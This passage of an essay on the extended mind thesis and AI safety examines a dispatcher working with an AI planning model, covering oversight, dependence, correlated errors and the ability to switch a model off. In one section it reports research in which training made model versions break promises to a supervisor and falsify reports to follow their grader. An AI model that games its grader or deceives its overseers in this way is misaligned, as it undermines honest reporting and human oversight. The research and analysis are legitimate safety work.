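The dispatcher who never checks fits Smart's criteria better than the person with the sign. Planning the trailer swap is clearly cognitive, and the dispatcher and the model do it together. The dispatcher starts each exchange, but the model controls most of what happens after that. In Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation, the case has moved from A[E] towards E[A], an AI system that a person extends. This can happen even when the model is restricted to text, because the dispatcher supplies whatever the text specifies.

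The hired worker may even have more say than this dispatcher. Someone on RentAHuman can read the task, consider the price and decline. The dispatcher is officially the tool's user, but stopped making that kind of choice long ago.

### Helping to form the intention

In all of these cases, one side has a task and the other helps with it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo consider cases where the system helps form the intention itself. They imagine someone at a conference who calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker gratefully finishes the sentence with it. The speaker already held the opinion, but the colleague supplied its final wording.

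Their definition of midtended cognition involves a person X, a generative system Y and a product Z. Midtention occurs when Y's contributions become part of X's intentional production of Z, and X keeps some sense of agency or authorship over Z. They compare it to pottery. A potter discovers the final shape partly through the clay's resistance, and generative AI is like clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands.

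They describe such cases on two scales. "Width" is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written or read. "Depth" is how finely the person's and the system's contributions are interwoven. At the shallow end, the two exchange finished products or whole sentences. Further along, they alternate word by word or note by note. At the deepest levels, which remain mostly out of reach, the system would work directly with the person's body or brain.

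Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo place ordinary exchanges with ChatGPT at the shallow end of these scales and call them conversation. The trailer plan belongs there and is not a case of midtention after all, because the model delivers the whole plan and the dispatcher can then accept or reject it.

A writing assistant would be a clearer case. Suppose the dispatcher starts a message to the second driver, "Can you meet the trailer at", before choosing a place. The software suggests "the depot off the next exit", and the dispatcher presses a key to accept. The dispatcher wanted to save the load and had begun to ask for help, but formed the intention to use that depot only as the suggestion appeared.

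This gives the dispatcher less chance to check than a conversation does. A dispatcher who receives a plan in conversation can compare it with the drivers' records before deciding, but here accepting the suggested words is almost the same as making the decision. Even if the depot's owner has paid for the suggestion, the dispatcher may later say sincerely that the choice was their own.

That sincerity is also a problem for the definition. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that people may adopt a suggestion because it is close to what they would have written anyway, or out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is worse. A sense of authorship can follow in every case, so it is a poor guide to how much of the intention came from the person. The definition describes an experience well, but to determine who chose the depot, we need to know what the dispatcher would have written without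 the suggestion.

### Assistants and the four original conditions

Clark and Chalmers described a resource that a person constantly uses, can easily consult, automatically endorses and has filled with information they endorsed in the past. Whether a present assistant meets these conditions depends partly on which of its contents one considers. Many assistants compose new answers and also keep a memory of each user between conversations. That memory can include facts the user asked the assistant to save and notes the software made about the user.

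| Condition | New answers | Facts the user saved | Notes the software made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | For heavy users | For heavy users | For heavy users |
| Easy access | Yes, when online | Usually | Often only through the answers they influence |
| Automatic endorsement | Varies, and often unwise | Usually | Not if the user has never seen them |
| Past endorsement | No | Yes | Not unless the user reviewed them |

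Frequent use of AI is common but far from universal. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, cites a survey in which 31% of US adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. That figure covers more than assistants, and frequent use falls short of Otto's standard, which is rarely acting without consulting the notebook. The dispatcher who asks the model about every load meets this standard at work but may never think of the model at home.

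Access is easier than it was for Otto in one respect. Smart notes that people can reach the same online information through many devices, so they don't have to carry one particular object everywhere. But Otto's entry is in the notebook before he looks, whereas the model generates a new answer only when someone asks for it. If the dispatcher asks twice, the model may recommend two different depots. The dispatcher has constant access to a source of plans, which is more like having an adviser on call than having a belief.

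*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* rejects the comparison with Otto over the condition of automatic endorsement. It argues that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, but people should fact-check a language model, because models express high confidence whether or not their answers are right. It cites research in which models mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100% regardless of their accuracy. Someone who uses a model well will therefore not endorse its answers automatically.

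The research on confidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may judge their own reliability better, though the argument would still hold after some improvement wherever mistakes have serious consequences. But the conclusion covers only people who use models well. Clark and Chalmers's condition concerns what people actually do, and many people endorse answers without checking them, so a model can meet the condition for them but not for careful users.

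*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* therefore prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account, which doesn't require automatic endorsement. Other papers use different criteria and reach more favourable verdicts. *System 0*, which presents AI as a layer of processing before both intuitive and deliberate thought, builds on Heersmink's criteria and argues that AI systems meet key conditions for extending the mind. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) distinguishes cognitive integration from tool use by three criteria: adaptation in both directions, functional equivalence and causal coupling. It finds that the preconditions can already be observed in deployed systems. An assistant that people rightly question can do well on either list, because trust is only one of Heersmink's graded dimensions and is not among the three criteria in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*.

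The condition that the user must have endorsed the information in the past draws the sharpest distinction among an assistant's contents. New advice fails this condition, and so do notes that the software makes about a user, unless the user has read and accepted them. Hernández-Orallo and Vold predicted in 2019 that AI extenders would learn about their users and adapt to them. Such adaptation couples the user and the assistant more closely, but it also adds information that the user never endorsed.

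A fact that the user asked the assistant to save is much more like an entry in Otto's notebook. Suppose the dispatcher tells the assistant in March that the depot closes at six, then forgets. In November the assistant plans a delivery for half past five because of that fact. If the dispatcher uses the assistant constantly and trusts it, the saved fact comes close to meeting all four conditions, and it guides what the dispatcher does.

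But Otto looks up the address himself and sees what he wrote. In the dispatcher's case, the assistant's software found the closing time and passed it to the model, much as the app did in Digital Andy, and the dispatcher saw only the finished plan. If the depot now stays open until eight, the dispatcher may keep rushing to meet the old deadline without knowing there is an entry to correct.

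## What does the composite view add to safety arguments?

Testing the freight model alone would not reveal the outdated closing time, because the model plans correctly from the entry it receives. The dispatcher, in turn, reasonably accepts a plan that looks sensible. The fault is in how the two are connected. Faults like this are the best reason for safety researchers to study a person and an advisory system together, whether or not the pair is a single agent. Someone who holds the embedded view, on which only the dispatcher thinks, can also get most of the benefits of studying them together.

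### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

An AI system that is not an agent could still be part of a dangerous one, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack. The answer-only argument is therefore invalid, since its premise that the AI system is not an agent does not establish its conclusion that using the system creates no dangerous agent.

Suppose the freight model is a pure predictor, like the one in Scientist AI, and only estimates how likely a plan is to deliver the load on time. The dispatcher asks it about three plans.

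| Plan | Probability of arriving on time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the motorway to reopen | 0.30 |
| Hire a driver from an agency | 0.70 |
| Send the second driver, who has 40 minutes of legal driving time left | 0.85 |

The dispatcher is in a hurry and picks the plan with the highest number. The model has not preferred any plan, and all three estimates may be accurate. But the pair has now done what an agent does when it maximises a score:

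chosen plan = the plan with the highest P(on time | plan)

Together, the dispatcher and the model have also put a tired driver on the road, because the dispatcher asked only about punctuality. Someone who examined either one alone could easily miss the danger, since the model had no goal and the dispatcher meant no harm.

This argument doesn't need the extended mind thesis. On the embedded view, the dispatcher used good predictions to answer too narrow a question, but the driver is equally tired on either view. The argument shows that a safe component doesn't guarantee a safe system, but not that any particular pair is dangerous. An office with a flawed model could also be safe if its load board blocks illegal assignments.

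Experiments on teams of AI agents give some idea of how much a whole can differ from its parts. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

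No program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. That would cost $108,000, or $1,080 averaged over all 100 patients, not counting the cost of discharges. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's, or 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

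These gaps were hard to predict. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Testing only single agents, or only one of the two tasks, would have given a poor idea of how a team would behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program, so they were less likely to test the whole program or fix the problems they found. In an analysis across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but the difference shrank to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether agents tested the program, discovered the problem and tried to fix it. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

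All the agents in the study were Claude models, so the comparison to a dispatcher working with a model is only an analogy. It suggests looking for cases where the dispatcher assumes that the plan takes driving hours into account, while the model, which can't see the records, plans as if someone else had checked them. In the study, having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written statement of the safety requirements with a designated safety lead who could change any part of the program.

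### Testing the dispatcher

If a person and an AI tool can be unsafe together even when each looks safe alone, someone has to test them together. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend certifying AI extenders by testing them with a variety of users, and especially by testing what happens when the tool changes or stops working. Often the main safety worry is the person who has lost the tool, which they write as A[∅].

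A freight company that followed this advice would need at least four sets of results. The figures here are invented.

| Who makes the assignments | Good assignments, of 100 | Choice of one particular depot when others would do |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher, before the model arrives | 70 | 20% |
| The model, with staff carrying out every plan as written | 80 | 65% |
| The dispatcher with the model | 85 | 60% |
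| The dispatcher, a year later, without the model | 62 | 45% |

Comparing the model's plans with what the dispatcher and model produce together shows how much the dispatcher adds, which here is five good assignments in every hundred. If the dispatcher never checked the plans, the two rows would be nearly identical, and the company would learn that the person it had put there for safety was stopping almost no bad assignments. Since the result depends on the dispatcher as well as the model, the company couldn't certify the model once and apply the result to every dispatcher.

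The last row shows two separate problems. The dispatcher has lost some skill and still prefers one depot that the model used to recommend. If the depot's owner paid for those recommendations, the payment still influences the dispatcher's choices after the model is gone. A comparison with dispatchers who never used the model would help rule out other causes, such as a change in the roads or in the depot's prices.

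There is some evidence that biases can outlast the system that caused them. *Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute in which people did a simulated medical diagnosis task with help from a biased AI system. They continued to reproduce its bias when they later worked without it. An evaluation that ended when the model was switched off would miss this effect.

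The company should also trace how an error travels, as Hutchins did on the ship's bridge. A convenient way to record this comes from Srinivasan and colleagues, who ask whether anyone tested for a harm, discovered it and tried to fix it. Suppose the company runs 50 simulated loads in which the model's plan would take a driver past the legal limit. The dispatcher looks up the hours for 30 of them, notices the problem in 24 and changes the plan in 18. The other 32 plans go to the drivers, who object to 12, so 20 would have reached the road.

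Where the errors got through matters more than the total. In 20 cases the dispatcher never looked up the hours, so displaying them beside each plan might help most. In 6 cases the dispatcher looked but missed the problem, which suggests a confusing record or a lack of training. In another 6 the dispatcher saw the problem and sent the plan anyway, perhaps because nobody had made it clear who was allowed to delay a load. A test of the model would not distinguish these cases, because the plan was bad in all 50.

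Another thing to measure is how strongly the model influences the dispatcher. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, suggest using mutual information, which is how much one learns about the person's decisions by knowing the AI system's. If there are two equally common options and the dispatcher follows the model 90% of the time, whichever option it recommends, then the mutual information is

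1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

Following every recommendation would give 1 bit, and ignoring them all would give 0. But a good dispatcher and a good model will often choose the same plan because they are both right, and this measure can't distinguish that agreement from influence. To find out whether the model changes the decision, the company would have to randomly vary the recommendations it gives dispatchers for the same simulated load. Gutoreva and colleagues' second suggestion, measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI system's under matched conditions, comes closer to such a test.

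They also draw on a distinction between relying on an AI system too often or too rarely and relying on it in the wrong cases. Suppose the model has the better plan for 70 loads in 100 and the dispatcher has the better plan for the other 30. A dispatcher who overrules the model 30 times is relying on it as often as they should. But if they choose those 30 loads at random, their own plan will be better for only about 9 of them.

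None of these tests depends on whether the model is part of the dispatcher's mind, so supporters of the embedded view have as much reason to run them. The composite view adds a reason to test more than the model alone.

### Taking the model away

The results without the model also suggest an aim for designers. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that people should be able to remove an AI extender "without disabling the user". By their definition, people who lose an extender do no better than they did before they had it. If "without disabling" means that they should also do no worse, people who lose an ideal extender would perform exactly as well as they did before they had it.

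A minimum standard is more useful. The company could decide that an office is safe if its dispatchers make at least 65 good assignments in 100 without the model. A dispatcher who falls from 70 to 66 would still pass, while one who falls to 62 would need practice. The company could schedule a day without the model every few weeks, keep the maps and drivers' records in a form people can use unaided, and keep a separate written copy of anything the assistant has saved about depots and customers.

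This matters for safety because switching a system off is one of the simplest responses to finding that it is dangerous. A company whose dispatchers can't work without the model will be slow to switch it off, even if it learns that the model is very dangerous.

The extended mind thesis can instead support an argument against withdrawing a model. If the model is part of the dispatcher's mind, taking it away looks more like injuring the dispatcher than like taking back equipment. Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that nobody should interfere with people's extended minds without permission, or remove parts of them because the person can no longer pay. That is a good argument for protecting users from their suppliers, but if it applied without exceptions, it would also prevent the removal of a dangerous model that its user wanted to keep.

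A weaker version of the argument works without the thesis. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) holds that even if an AI system is only scaffolding, systematically disrupting the setting in which someone reasons requires a justification in proportion to what is lost. It also argues that users often have evidence that institutions lack about whether a system is helping them or making them dependent. That evidence deserves weight, although a dispatcher whose skills have declined may be the last to notice. The proportional test gives sensible results in the freight office. A risk of exhausted drivers justifies switching off the model at once, while a small saving on the subscription might justify doing so only with a month's notice.

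### Letting only the human steer

The composite view also inspired a proposal for how people should work with AI. *Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) starts from the premise that a person and a language model can form an agent, and its plan aims to ensure that all of the agent's goals come from the person. A footnote says that the AI systems in the plan are not agents in any sense, but that the human and the AI together function as an agent.

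The plan relied on "base" models, trained only to predict text. Kees and Janus call these models simulators. A simulator assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the document and repeats. Small changes at the start can send the text in completely different directions, and the model has no overall goal that would bring it back. Developers usually treated this as a flaw, but Kees and Janus wanted to leave it alone because they thought correcting it meant building a dangerous agent.

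Janus's main tool was Loom, a program that displays many possible continuations of a text as the branches of a tree. The user reads several, picks the best, discards the rest and branches again, usually within a paragraph. Janus wrote very little by hand and steered the text mostly by choosing among continuations. Picking one continuation out of eight supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits of selection, as much as answering three yes-or-no questions. Twenty such choices supply 60 bits, enough to single out one path among about a billion billion.

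Kees and Janus distinguish a cyborg from a person who consults an oracle. A base model isn't aimed at answering questions, because a correct answer is only one of many ways a document that starts with a question could continue. To make it a good oracle, developers have to make it aim at correct answers, keep track of long problems, stick to the facts and behave reliably. An agent needs the same abilities, so Kees and Janus think an oracle looks much like an agent in a box with a narrow channel to the outside. Someone who consults an oracle lets a second set of preferences influence their thinking, whereas in a cyborg "the human is the only one steering".

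They did not think this would be easy. They saw a significant risk of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency, partly because nobody had a precise account of what agency is. They also noted that usefulness and agency tend to increase together. For example, an engineer can improve a missile's accuracy only so far by changing its shape. Beyond that, the engineer has to install a computer that corrects its course, and the missile then does some of the steering.

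One reader of the essay objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. Another expected a failure to look less like a struggle between the human and the machine than like new goals that neither had before. A third argued that the unqualified claim about steering is false, because some steering also happens within each passage the model writes. Janus's own account supports this third objection, since three bits of selection are very little compared with what a paragraph contains, and Janus reports getting far more out of the model than seemed to go in.

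One reader also raised a practical objection based on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a person has to do a share *h* of the work and the machine does the rest instantly, the whole process can become at most 1/*h* times faster. If *h* is 40%, the limit is 2.5 times. The reader expected cyborgism to speed up research by less than half and thought autonomous agents would do better.

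Cyborgism is now mostly of historical interest, because its premise no longer describes the leading models. The essay warned that training with human feedback was already making models more goal-directed, and developers continued in that direction. The models that Srinivasan and colleagues tested can divide a project into parts, write the programs and run them. By the essay's own standard, a person working with one of these models is not the only one steering. Someone can still use a base model with Loom, but would lose most of what the later training added.

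Kees and Janus hoped that people would come to steer a model as if it were part of their own cognition, but their safety argument doesn't depend on the extended mind thesis. It depends on the model having no goals and the person making the choices, and a supporter of the embedded view can accept both. The thesis also wouldn't make the plan safe now, because counting a model as part of someone's mind doesn't remove any goals the model has.

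### What the dispatcher never sees

Proponents of cyborgism tried to keep the AI system's preferences out of the human-AI pair. In more recent work, Gutoreva and colleagues assume that those preferences are already part of it. They argue that constraining an AI system from outside cannot achieve safety, because these systems already influence what people notice, which options they consider and how they reason. They propose "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI system limit and correct each other. People keep responsibility for goals, values and judgement in context, while the system contributes speed and finds patterns in large amounts of information.

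In practice, a system should show where its information comes from and how uncertain it is, make sources easy to compare, and prompt people to check when the stakes are high. For example, the freight model could end the plan for the trailer with "I have not seen the second driver's hours". Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks direct validation and that how to measure ideas like co-regulation remains an open problem.

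Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) base their argument on "System 0", an artificial layer beneath both that processes information before the person starts to think about it. In *Can AI Expand the Human Mind* (Communications of the ACM), the philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson suggests the name "System Beta" instead, to emphasise that this processing happens outside human cognition.

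Whatever its name, this layer causes a problem that checking answers can't solve. Suppose that software ranks the day's delayed loads and shows the dispatcher the ones that seem to need attention. Let *s* be the share of seriously troubled loads that it shows, and *c* the share of those that the dispatcher puts right. The share of serious problems that the dispatcher solves is then

*s* × *c*

If the software shows the dispatcher 60% of the problems and the dispatcher solves 60% of those, only 36% of all the problems get solved. Even a perfect dispatcher would solve no more than 60%, and might feel successful because they had dealt with everything on the screen. Someone has to look at loads the software ranked as unimportant to find the other 40%.

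A model that only answers questions has less of this power, because the dispatcher decides what to ask about. But its output still determines which options are mentioned. If it recommends one depot and leaves out another, the dispatcher may check the first thoroughly and never think of the second.

Ganapini and colleagues develop System 0 into a theory of "cognitive colonization", which they say happens when four things are true: the AI system has become part of how a person thinks, so that they take its results as their own; outside parties have set its aims; the person can't see those aims; and the person would reject them on reflection. All four could be true of the dispatcher who never checks the system's recommendations, when the depot's owner pays for them. Ganapini and colleagues argue that colonization is worse than deferring to an authority, since someone who doesn't experience the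 influence as external has nothing to refuse.

Ganapini and colleagues also use the point to criticise Shaw and Nave's idea of cognitive surrender. Shaw and Nave describe AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, but Ganapini and colleagues reply that people can't surrender to part of themselves. If the dispatcher surrenders to the model, then the model isn't part of the dispatcher's mind.

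This is the only safety argument here that explicitly relies on the extended mind thesis, and it probably doesn't need to. The evidence that biases persist fits the embedded view at least as well. A student can keep repeating a bad textbook's mistakes long after closing it, but we don't conclude from this that the textbook was part of the student's mind. In Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation, a bias that remains after the AI system is gone is something the person has internalised. The formula for unsolved problems is also the same whether or not the software counts as part of the person's mind.

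Gutoreva and colleagues' practical advice also doesn't depend on the thesis. Their stronger claim, that outside constraints can't produce safety, is harder to accept. A load board that blocks illegal assignments is such a constraint, and it would protect the second driver without changing how the dispatcher thinks. It would do nothing about a biased choice between two legal depots, where their approach has more to offer.

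### Systems that nobody designed

The pair may also be too small a unit. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that people who use AI services are becoming parts of much larger systems. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems eventually become "hyperintelligent", meaning either more capable than people at everything or, like present language models, far better at some things and worse at others.
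2. One or more such systems form a "global brain", a worldwide network that adapts as a whole and includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People connect to it as "dynamical nodes", which both send information to the network and respond to what it sends back.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

A camera on a beach is also a node, but it only sends information, while the dispatcher does both. Schneider thinks the first and third premises are already true. She is less sure about the second but expects it to become true within five to ten years unless something unforeseen happens.

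Schneider calls her safety worry the megasystem control problem. Different companies build AI services that compete, exchange information and react to one another. Each company can test its own product, but nobody has the authority or knowledge to control how the services behave together. Schneider compares studying the services one at a time to explaining how a flock moves by studying a single bird.

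A modest version of the problem could arise on the motorway. Suppose twenty freight companies have trailers behind the accident, and their dispatchers all look at the same traffic map and ask similar models what to do. The models all recommend the depot off the next exit, which has room for eight trailers. The queue blocks the exit and appears on the map, so the dispatchers ask again and all send their trailers to the next depot, where the same thing happens. Each pair of dispatcher and model could have passed its own evaluation, so finding this fault would require testing many pairs at once.

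This falls well short of a global brain, which by Schneider's definition must have many of the abilities of a human brain and must either pursue its own goals or be under an organisation's control. People produced such patterns long before AI, in traffic jams and bank runs. Her evidence that AI services will develop shared goals is also weak. In one of her examples, an OpenAI experiment, teams of AI players learned to hoard objects in a game of hide-and-seek. This shows that unexpected strategies can emerge, but we can infer little from it about the internet. Her argument is more convincing as a warning about where to look than as a forecast.

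The composite view also reveals a limit on what users can know. Several networks may use the same app for different purposes, and some of their parts may be secret. Schneider concludes that people may not know the nature of the system they belong to, or even how many such systems there are. A dispatcher can find out who supplies the freight model, but probably not who else receives the dispatcher's questions or what those recipients do with them.

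Schneider says her argument does not entail extended cognition. She doubts that using a laptop extends anyone's mind, though she thinks a well-integrated brain implant could. A person can be a node whether or not the technology extends their mind, just as a bearing taker belongs to the navigation team without sharing a mind with the plotter.

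## What does the composite view hide?

Treating a dispatcher and a model as one agent helps reveal faults in how they work together. But it can hide the company that supplies the model, the number of other people who use it, the dispatcher's power to refuse, conflict between the dispatcher and the model, and the question of who is to blame when a plan goes wrong.

### A part with tendencies of its own

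Otto's notebook doesn't favour one museum over another, but a trained model may have tendencies that its user doesn't share. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

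Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from several stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then changed what each version believed about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In these, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
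2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a programming task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

A model that sides with its developers should break the promise more often when it believes the leadership wants the task finished. The late version broke it less often in that case. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

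A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users or with the leadership. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

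The results show that continued training can strengthen a tendency that neither users nor developers want. But they come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the extra training on invented documents could have changed the models in other ways. The run also included no safety training, so the results don't show that a finished assistant behaves like this.

Suppose the freight model's grader had scored plans by how good they looked to experienced dispatchers. A model that pursued high scores might leave out the second driver's remaining hours, because mentioning them would make the plan look worse. The dispatcher wants a safe delivery, but the model's training favours a plan that looks good, and saying that "the pair decided to send the second driver" hides that difference.

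A defender of the composite view can reply that one agent may have conflicting desires. Otto might want both to see the exhibition and to save money, and he would still be one agent. The dispatcher and the model could similarly be one agent with conflicting tendencies.

That is a fair reply, but Otto can often find his conflict by asking himself what he wants. The dispatcher can't find the model's tendencies that way, and asking the model may not help either. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training partly because a capable model may recognise that a preference stated in a question is a test and answer accordingly. So even someone who accepts the composite description has to examine the model separately.

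### The company behind the model

The supplier, not the dispatcher, chose the grader. It also decides when to update the model and whether to keep offering it. Hostile scaffolding is the worst case, but a well-meaning supplier has the same power.

In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink describe an architect, Anna, who works out her designs with a computer program. If its makers change the program radically, she may lose abilities that she thought of as her own. Even an update that keeps every function but changes how users reach it can make her worse at her job for a while. She may be unable to refuse the update, because the program may depend on online services that are also changing, and an old version may be open to attack.

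In a harder case, a company tests a memory app with people who have Alzheimer's disease, and they come to rely on it. The company then redesigns the app to help millions of people and can no longer afford to maintain the testers' version. Clowes and colleagues suggest that someone who compares total benefits and harms might accept the testers' loss, while someone who starts from individual rights might forbid it. Either way, the decision belongs to the company, which is not part of the unit that a tester and the app form.

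Many users may depend on the same company. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns of a single point of failure when critical functions rely on a few cloud and model providers. If the freight model's supplier has an outage, every office that uses the model loses it at the same time, including offices whose dispatchers check every answer.

The best reply is that the extended mind thesis can make the supplier's power more visible. The argument against taking a model away from its user also applies to changing it. In later work that Clowes and colleagues quote, Vold and Hernández-Orallo would require informed consent for updates as well.

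A strict rule of this kind would go too far. Clowes and colleagues imagine an app that supplies facts about women's basketball, sometimes wrongly because of a bug. Fixing the bug changes what users will believe, but they would hardly object, because they want true facts. The freight company could ask for something more limited, such as advance notice of any change to how the model chooses between depots. It could make the same request under the embedded view, but the extended view explains why a dispatcher might regard an unannounced change as more than poor customer service.

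### A thousand dispatchers, one adviser

Someone who studies one dispatcher and one model can easily forget that the same model advises many other people. Suppose 1,000 dispatchers each ask for a plan on the same morning. If each has a separate adviser, each adviser might err in 1% of cases, independently of the others. If they all share one adviser with the same error rate, each error affects all 1,000 dispatchers at once.

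| | 1,000 independent advisers | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong plans | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 99 |
| Chance of no wrong plans | About 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 wrong plans | Less than 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are wrong | Practically zero | 1% |

An evaluation of any single pair would give an error rate of 1% in both worlds. But a region with enough spare drivers to rescue 50 loads could cope with almost every morning in the first world, while in the second it would need no spare drivers on 99 mornings in 100 and more than it had on the other. A second opinion from the same model also adds nothing, whereas two independent advisers would both be wrong only once in 10,000 cases.

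Real advisers fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *n* be the number of users, *p* the error rate and ρ the correlation between any two users' errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then

*n* *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

For the 1,000 dispatchers, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 3 wrong plans to about 32. Adding dispatchers would bring the share of wrong plans closer to 1% if their errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.1 the share's standard deviation stays at about 3 percentage points, even with a million dispatchers.

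Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces its formal study to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

Buying from different suppliers may do little to help offices if the suppliers' models have similar weaknesses. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies language-model agents in financial markets, concludes that using more models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures. It recommends auditing whole populations of models for correlation, as well as evaluating each model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates small investors who all take advice based on one model. In the simulation, making the automatic rules less synchronised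 reduced market-wide selling, but diversifying the providers didn't. These results come from models of financial markets and may not carry over to freight, where a bad plan doesn't change a price that all the other advisers are watching.

Agreement between advisers doesn't prove that they share a fault. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected, and that they may agree because some questions are easy and others are hard. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent across all questions, they would both be right or both be wrong 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Now suppose that both models always get the easier half of the questions right, and that each gets 60% of the rest right, independently of the other. They still score 80%, but they now agree on 76% of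 questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly avoids this difficulty by measuring how often two models give the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong. If a question has three wrong options and the models choose among them at random, they will match a third of the time. A much higher rate would need another explanation, which could be that one wrong option is very tempting.

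A shared adviser also has an advantage, since its supplier can correct a fault for all 1,000 dispatchers at once. The dispatchers can restore some independence by checking its plans themselves. If each has a 60% chance of noticing that a plan is wrong, a morning on which the adviser fails produces about 400 bad plans instead of 1,000. But this only works if the dispatchers are able and willing to reject the adviser's plans.

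### Can the dispatcher still refuse?

The answer-only argument relies on a person who can refuse. Once the dispatcher and the model count as one agent, a refusal becomes harder to describe, because an agent that makes a plan and then doesn't carry it out looks indecisive or faulty. A manager who judged the pair by how smoothly it turned plans into deliveries would count every refusal against it, including those that kept tired drivers off the road.

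Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that a person who works with AI tools may lose the "final word". Reko, one of their invented characters, gets an assistant that schedules his tasks, suggests replies to messages and sometimes advises him to drop a task. It works well at first, but eventually his choices come from the assistant and he no longer feels in charge of them. He could stop using it, but going back to old habits takes willpower, and his own ability to decide may have weakened. Opting out becomes even harder once other people and services expect everyone to use such a tool, as they now do with smartphones.

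A dispatcher can also have the right to refuse and good reasons not to use it. Suppose the company blames the dispatcher for a late load if the dispatcher overruled the model, but blames the supplier if the dispatcher followed it. The dispatcher thinks the load has a 70% chance of arriving on time under the model's plan and a 90% chance under their own. Overruling the model is better for the load, but it exposes the dispatcher to a 10% risk of blame, while following it exposes them to none. Hernández-Orallo and Vold use the term extended "zombies" for people whom companies use to get around rules on autonomous systems. A blame rule like this one could create them without anyone intending it.

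A defender of the composite view can reply that people often refuse their own plans. Someone who writes an angry letter and decides not to post it is still one agent. An extender may strengthen this ability. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious and can stop himself only with enormous effort. He gets a watch that detects the signs of an attack and reminds him to calm down, which helps him refuse his impulses, and his behaviour improves. A freight model that required the second driver's hours before recommending anyone would help the dispatcher in a similar way.

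So close coupling doesn't have to weaken the ability to refuse. But Ilari's watch helps him do what he already wants, whereas to refuse a bad plan, the dispatcher has to form a view that differs from the model's.

### Who answers for the plan?

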